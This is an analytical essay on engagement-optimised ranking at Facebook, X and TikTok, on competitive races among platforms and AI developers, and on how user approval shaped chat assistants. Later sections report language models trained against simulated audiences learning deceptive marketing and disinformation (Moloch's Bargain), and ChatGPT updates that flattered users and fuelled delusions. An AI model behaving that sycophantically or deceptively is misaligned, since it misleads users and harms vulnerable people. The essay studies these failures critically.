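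Another leaked post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long test of three ways to slow the spread of reshares in countries at risk of violence. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Facebook had introduced the MSI score in the name of well-being, but it had become one of the growth metrics that a safety measure had to protect.

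Concern about reputation could also change how many points a reaction earned. When the points system began, an angry face counted five times as much as a like, because Facebook took any emoji reaction as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). The company later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, then planned to cut it to zero in autumn 2020. According to Metz, the team had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

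Facebook eventually went much further by showing users less news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked 40 news organisations and found that reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news rose. Reactions to news rose again after Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the policy in 2025. After years of political criticism, Meta was evidently able to reduce the visibility of a whole category of engaging content. The policy may have cost it little, since people reacted more to other pages in the meantime.

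### Demoting posts that users called "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) draws on an internal summary to describe experiments from 2020 that provide the clearest evidence of how Facebook weighed harm against use. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world".

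A team at Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower in the feed. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company counts these visits as sessions, and executives watch the number closely. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried something else.

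In the second experiment, the feed demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds than in the first version, and neither sessions nor time spent went down. Facebook approved this version, taking as much of the improvement as it could without losing visits.

The report gives no figures for the fall in sessions or the difference in objectionable content, so it is hard to weigh the improvement Facebook turned down against the visits it would have lost. Usage was not the only obstacle to such changes. People familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had restricted a tool for demoting posts that attract hateful comments, because it would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who oversaw the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, denied that Facebook had shelved projects over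 politics or usage.

### How a platform with good intentions could make the same mistake

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation for engagement-optimised feeds that does not depend on advertising. They imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

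In their model each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's judgement is what counts as the user's welfare. The thoughtful side wants to see some number of posts, N on average, and gets a benefit v from each. Every post also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each post there is a probability p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one. Only when this does not happen can the thoughtful side decide whether to leave. Someone who has had enough will therefore see another p/(1 − p) posts on average before getting away, which gives

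session length = N + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = N × (v − W) − W × p/(1 − p).

Suppose that v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| | N | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile posts | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting posts | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more tempting posts | 10 | 0.85 | 15.7 if the user came | −0.7 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from 10 posts to 14. They would score the same in an A/B test that measured session length, though one makes the user happier and the other takes away most of the benefit. In the last row, the user's thoughtful side expects to lose from the visit, so the user does not open the app. A platform that kept making its content more tempting would see engagement climb steadily until people suddenly quit. This resembles the way some heavy users delete their accounts.

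*Choosing the Right Weights* gives another reason why a benevolent platform might lean on clicks. In its model, the best weight for an action, from the user's point of view, is proportional to

(how well the action indicates value) ÷ (the variance of the predictions).

If survey answers indicate value three times as well as clicks do, but predictions of those answers have six times the variance, the survey should get half the weight of clicks. This variance is a real problem because few people answer surveys, while nearly everyone clicks.

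A feed may be full of things people regret because the company is protecting its advertising revenue, or because it has misjudged what its users would prefer. These explanations predict different behaviour once the company learns what users would prefer. A company that had only been mistaken would change the ranking even if people then visited less, whereas one protecting its revenue would change it only as far as it could without losing visits.

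Facebook's experiment comes close to this test, and the result favours the revenue explanation. The company had asked its users, could predict their answers, and chose the weaker version after the number of sessions fell. A sincere executive could still have read that fall as a sign that people liked the new feed less, which is the inference Kleinberg and colleagues warn against. The summary's writers seem not to have read it that way, since they called the results good apart from sessions, but they did not make the decision.

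A better test would keep some users on the stronger version for a year and regularly ask them whether they were glad they spent time on it. If they were happier but visited less, and the company knew this and still refused the change, a mistake about users' preferences could not explain the refusal. Comparisons with subscription services would also help, because a service with a fixed fee earns nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing. If its recommendations included just as much content that users regretted watching, that would be evidence against advertising as the cause. Netflix, which carried no adverts for most of its history, came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because viewing data were more plentiful. This supports the view that services optimise for engagement because it is easier to measure, though subscribers who watch a lot are probably also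 less likely to cancel.

### Whether people want what they engage with

Both explanations assume a gap between what users do and what they would choose on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

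The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
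| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

As the last two rows show, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site than a chronological one, and a company looking only at those tests would have seen no sign of the problem.

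Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Giving users what they say they want would bring the feed closer to their intended values, but not necessarily the public's. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

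The gap may arise from which actions carry the most weight. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The posts available from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the ranking promoted posts that ran slightly against those values (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the promoted posts very slightly matched Republicans' values.

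Likes and reposts fitted people's values, but replies fitted them much less well, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's ranking formula has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may lead X to show the person more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues consider this mechanism likely but say it still needs to be tested in an experiment. Their record of what people did contains only 961 actions by 149 participants.

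An experiment with a mock news site supports part of the idea. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had 1,534 people choose articles from lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others gave much more weight to likes and shares than to clicks, and were separate for left, centre and right. With the separate lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side. People with extreme views were the most likely to like or share what they read, so the articles they preferred rose in the list for everyone in their group. The experiment changed the weights and the personalisation together, but simulations suggest that personalisation had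 the larger effect.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap between stated and revealed preferences when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who reached this stage, 34 showed a gap.

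The 20 participants who went on to full interviews each built a news feed for an imaginary person from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by total engagement, and were less similar to that feed than random orderings were. Participants said they wanted quality and that the platforms' algorithms favoured engagement. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more.

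The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out the four people who didn't have one. People may also choose more virtuously for an imaginary reader than for themselves, which could explain why these feeds had a healthy mix of political views while the simulated Twitter feed lost most of the opposing ones.

### The experiments around the 2020 election

The largest direct tests did not find that engagement ranking makes people's politics angrier, even if it makes their feeds angrier. Academics ran these experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on both platforms, but the change had no significant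 effect on their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed did not clearly improve what users saw, either. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language, but on both platforms it contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another of the experiments, in which cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had singled out. According to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, this substantially reduced the political news and untrustworthy content that users saw. It also reduced their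 clicks and reactions, so the company would have had to give up engagement to get the improvement.

These results count against the claim that ranking by engagement quickly changes people's political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence on whether a feed shows people what they want to see, the separate question that Milli and colleagues asked. The experiments also changed the feeds of individual users while publishers and parties kept writing for the ordinary ranking. If the Polish party was right about why it turned negative, its posts would have been just as negative for a user switched to a chronological feed.

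Some evidence also suggests that switching off a ranking does not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their hostility to the other party, which is consistent with the Meta experiments' findings on polarisation. X's ranking differs from Facebook's, however, so the same may not hold for Facebook.

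Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. The 2020 experiments are consistent with that, but the internal warnings were narrower and concerned what the ranking encouraged people to publish. Joe Osborne, another spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That could be true even if a fall in visits was enough to block a change that had everything else in its favour.

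The company also argues that its interests and its users' interests align in the long run. In an internal training video about the 2018 change, an employee said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." There is some support for this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Where it does, a platform funded by advertising has a strong reason to act on what users say they want. It has much less reason to do so when they say they would rather not see something that keeps bringing them back.

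## Why users and competitors do not correct the divergence

The Facebook employee who said that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them was relying on market competition. If a feed wastes its users' time, a rival can build a better one, users can switch, and the company with the bad feed loses money. This works only if users can act on their own judgement, each user is better off leaving even when their friends stay, and the rival can make money from the better feed.

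### Using an app more than one wants to

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how far people's use of social media exceeds what they would choose for themselves. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their phone use, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

"Digital Addiction" (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes an experiment that paid some participants to cut back on social media and other smartphone apps for three weeks, at $2.50 for each hour avoided. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Other participants were given a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use instead of payment, and they used the apps 22 minutes a day less.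 This suggests that some of them had trouble controlling their use, since people without that problem would have had little reason to use the tool.

From these results the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions. People presumably do want the rest of their use, but without the unwanted 31%, the hypothetical platform that earned $30 million a day would lose about $9 million of that advertising revenue.

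A rival could in principle sell protection from this, but people who expect to use an app sensibly will not pay much for help doing so. The participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form.

### Products that users would pay to abolish

A person with perfect self-control may also stay on a platform because everyone else is there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) studied this in experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 college students.

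Economists usually value a free app by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. One experiment measured this by offering students real money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram, so by this measure both apps are worth a good deal to their users.

Participants were then asked about deactivating the accounts of all students at their university at once, including their own. In that case, the average TikTok user would pay $28 to make it happen, and the average Instagram user would pay $10.

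These answers do not contradict each other, because they come from different comparisons. The table shows them on one scale, with a campus where nobody has the app as zero.

| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except this student | −$87 | −$57 |

Once other students are on TikTok, a student is $59 better off joining than staying away, but she would be $28 better off if the app did not exist. Each user makes staying off the app worse for everyone else, because a student who is not on it may be left out socially. The standard measure misses this externality. Students without TikTok accounts would have paid even more than users for the others to leave, $67 on average. When Bursztyn and colleagues published the study in 2025, they again found that the apps'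 value was positive by the standard measure and negative after counting the effects on non-users.

Competitors cannot solve this problem, because a new company can offer a student a calmer app but cannot make everyone else on her campus stop using TikTok.

The average user's $59 gain from staying on the app also lets the operator make the app somewhat worse without losing her. Suppose a ranking change makes the app worth $30 less to her every four weeks. She is still $29 better off staying, as long as the others stay too, so the operator sees no departures.

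The participants were students, who may care more than most people about what their classmates are doing. A month off together may also have a novelty appeal that permanent closure would lack. If TikTok closed, many users would move to something similar. The study measured the value of whole platforms rather than of their ranking, and a better feed might reduce the harm without ending the trap.

### Two companies and one audience

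Competitors could pressure a platform to change if they earned more by behaving better. Suppose companies A and B run video apps that compete for the same audience. Each can run a feed that maximises viewing time, or a restrained feed that leaves out what users say they regret watching. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B maximises |
|---|---|---|
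| **A restrains** | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| **A maximises** | 120, 60 | 80, 80 |

The companies earn the most in total, $200 million, if both restrain. If both maximise, they earn only $160 million, because they compete for much the same hours, spend money on fees to popular creators and on engineering, and lose users who eventually quit in disgust. But each company earns $20 million more by maximising, whatever the other does. So both maximise and earn $80 million each, even if both chief executives understand the table perfectly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

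Competition therefore gives an operator more to gain from keeping its objective. When Facebook chose the weaker demotion of objectionable posts, it protected visits, some of which might otherwise have gone to other apps.

The dilemma disappears if any of the following holds:

- Maximising carries an extra cost of more than $20 million a year. A fine would do it, and so would advertisers leaving or engineers resigning. Each company would then restrain whatever the other did.
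- The companies expect to compete for years and can see each other's feeds. Each can then restrain for as long as the other does. Cheating gains $20 million this year and loses $20 million in every later year, so it does not pay if next year's profit counts for more than half as much as this year's.
- Something binds both at once, such as a law, or a legal settlement whose terms depend on what rivals do.
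- Both companies earn more when both maximise, say $110 million each instead of $80 million.

In the last case, the companies get the outcome they want and only the users lose. This looks the same as the dilemma from outside, because both feeds maximise viewing time in either case, but the companies should respond differently to regulation. They would welcome a rule that bound them all if they were caught in a dilemma, but would lobby against it if they profited from maximising together.

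The second condition is hard to meet because rivals can rarely inspect each other's ranking, and an agreement between them to hold back their products may break competition law.

### Creators and the models that write for them

Creators also compete. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) shows that a common defense of rewarding engagement, that it gives creators a reason to make better posts, is half right. In its model, creators compete for engagement by putting effort into quality or into tricks such as misleading headlines. Tricks attract engagement but annoy readers, who ignore posts that are not worth their time.

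A simplified version shows how effort on quality and effort on trickery become linked. Suppose a plain post is worth 1 to a reader. Each unit of quality adds 1 to that value and each unit of trickery subtracts 1, but a unit of either adds 1 to engagement. Tricks take less effort than quality, so a creator adds as many as possible and only enough quality to keep the reader from leaving.

| Trickery | Quality needed | Engagement | Value to the reader |
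|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 0 |

Quality and trickery rise together, a pattern that also appears in a set of Twitter data the paper analyzes. A platform could point to the fifth unit of quality as proof that its ranking works, even though the reader would have been better off with the plain post. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would gain nothing from adding quality or trickery and would supply plain posts. Engagement ranking can therefore leave users worse off than random recommendations, which is one of the paper's main results.

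Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read, because creators then use fewer of them and need less quality to make up for the annoyance.

In the model, ranking by quality would bring platforms more engagement than ranking by engagement does, so a company that could measure quality would have a commercial reason to switch.

Language models now write some of this material, and training can teach them the same lesson. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win against competing versions. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers and picked the versions they preferred.

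| Setting | Gain | Accompanying harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harms appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Nobody rewarded deception directly, but deceptive messages won often enough that the models learned to produce them.

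All of these figures are relative increases, so a 188.6% rise in disinformation could mean going from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to 58%. A more important limitation is that the simulated audience cannot return a faulty product, remember a broken promise or warn its friends, so the experiment leaves out most of the ways a real market might punish deception. It is good evidence of what a model learns from winning one choice at a time. Real customers might learn from being deceived, though they might also be easier to deceive the first time than the simulated audience.

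### The race among AI developers

Companies that build AI models face a choice like the one in the two-company table, but with much larger stakes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and every team loses everything.

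Another quantity, e, measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by d. The most safety the leader can afford is

s = d / e,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4. With e = 1 it can afford only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

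Adding teams raises the chance of disaster because the two most skilled teams are then likely to be closer in skill. The table shows the average chance of disaster when e = 1 and skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's skill, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that the risk rises when teams know how skilled their rivals are. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how small a cut in safety would put it in front, while a team without this knowledge can't be sure what it would gain by cutting safety. The result doesn't cover knowledge of rivals' safety work. A team that can see others being careful has less to fear from being careful itself.

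In the model, there is one race with one winner, and safety never makes a product more attractive to buyers. Actual companies release new AI systems every few months to customers who can compare them. The model is a good guide to which changes make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that they feared the automation of AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,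 and Meta*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed it. Geoff Penington, who signed from OpenAI, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems. The signatories know the pressure firsthand, but they work for companies that might prefer to blame rivals for their own choices.

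Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and in September he went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation for frontier companies, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. It also proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.

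The length of that wait gives a rough idea of how much acting alone would disadvantage a company. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone, but Anthropic adopted 14 for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, took the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so it accepted some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals.

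Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects this reasoning. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's answer is that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else (quoted at second hand in Downes (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If the new front-runner would be just as careful, stopping does the world no harm and may buy time, but if it would be much more reckless, stopping could make a disaster more likely.

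*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan for common rules "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that a large laboratory can spread the fixed cost of audits and assessments over one family of models and enormous revenue, but a firm making small custom models cannot.

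This objection is sound against a law that covers small models, but weaker against Amodei's outline, which is aimed at the frontier. Amodei also asks for things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. According to VandeHei and Allen, these include government authority to block training as well as releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further.

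Some suspicion remains, though, because rules for the frontier still make it more expensive for a newcomer to reach it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a speed limit suits whoever is ahead when it comes into force. A company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and a company protecting its lead would both ask for a common rule, so we cannot tell from the request alone which kind of company is making it. The request is still some evidence that the companies are not perfectly content with an unrestricted race. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws, only a voluntary agreement signed at the White House.

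### When restraint pays

In the two-company table, an extra cost of just over $20 million on maximising was enough to change both companies' choices, and a bad reputation can impose such a cost. Amodei calls the result a "Race to the Top". Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

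Amodei has an interest in this account, and recruits have reasons to flatter a new employer. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention a practice to fit in, which gives the other companies a false idea of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic raises other companies' standards by staying near the front of the field, which speeds up the race it wants to slow. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

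Anthropic's results at least show that a company can advertise its caution and prosper. Karpf mentions two consecutive profitable quarters and a lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay. A newly listed share can move that much for many reasons, but investors evidently did not panic. We can't tell from this whether Anthropic succeeded because of its caution or because its models were good.

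Reputation is most likely to work when the person who values restraint also makes the choice. An engineer chooses an employer, and a business that would suffer from a deceptive assistant chooses its supplier. A student on a campus full of TikTok users has much less choice about using it, and a job applicant whom a program rejects has no say in its use.

Sometimes a customer wants what the company refuses to supply. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk." According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly already negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

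## How user approval and retention shape chat assistants

Customers can also reward something that is bad for them, even when they are well placed to judge it. Users of a chat assistant choose the product, read its answers and can rate each one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But people tend to enjoy agreement, so training a model to win their approval can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

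### From a thumbs-up to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on several scores at once, which it calls reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance.

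| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 | Frank answer |
| 40% | 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | Flattering answer |

In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once user ratings count for more than a third of the total, even if nobody decides to favour flattery.

User ratings are tempting because they are free, while paid annotators are expensive (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Ratings also come from the people the product is for. But a user can only rate what she sees at the time, before acting on the advice.

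Engineers usually produce several candidate models and choose between them. OpenAI runs automatic tests of skills and safety, has staff talk to each candidate, and then gives promising ones to a small share of users in an A/B test. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. If training has pushed a model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, the model is likely to do well in the A/B test for the same reason, so the test is a poor check on it.

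### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

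The model generally did well on automatic tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It launched the model because of the users' response, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

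Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the same events for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions usage patterns only in general terms, so the evidence that retention helped HH win comes from these employees.

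The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a company messaging channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. Either way, people whose job was to judge the model's manner had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test.

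### The version that came back

OpenAI said the restored version, which dated from late March and which its staff called GG, gave more balanced responses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

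OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up signal in the April update, so GG must have become sycophantic in some other way. Removing the signal would eliminate one cause of sycophancy but leave the others.

The first signs of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The *Times* later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many people would have become ill anyway, or how much a less agreeable model would have helped. OpenAI could not have answered these questions either, because it was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

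*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers a little evidence on how conversations with chatbots grow long. It examined logs from people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. False claims by the chatbot to be sentient also went with longer conversations. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who were already deeply involved may have prompted them. Either way, an operator that measures success by message count would rate these conversations as unusually successful.

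### A safer model and a "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

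Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to withdraw GPT-4o altogether, but within days it restored the model for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, quotes Altman's reply to the protesters: "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees who could see it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone ordered a return to flattery. That month Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues,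 and customers could now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers could still use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that requests for the model's warmth had shaped its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the number of remaining users at about 100,000. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, including free users who had no access to GPT-4o, then the share among those who could choose it was higher. Still, OpenAI had little to lose by then from retiring it.

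OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and it expects people ChatGPT helps to keep subscribing.

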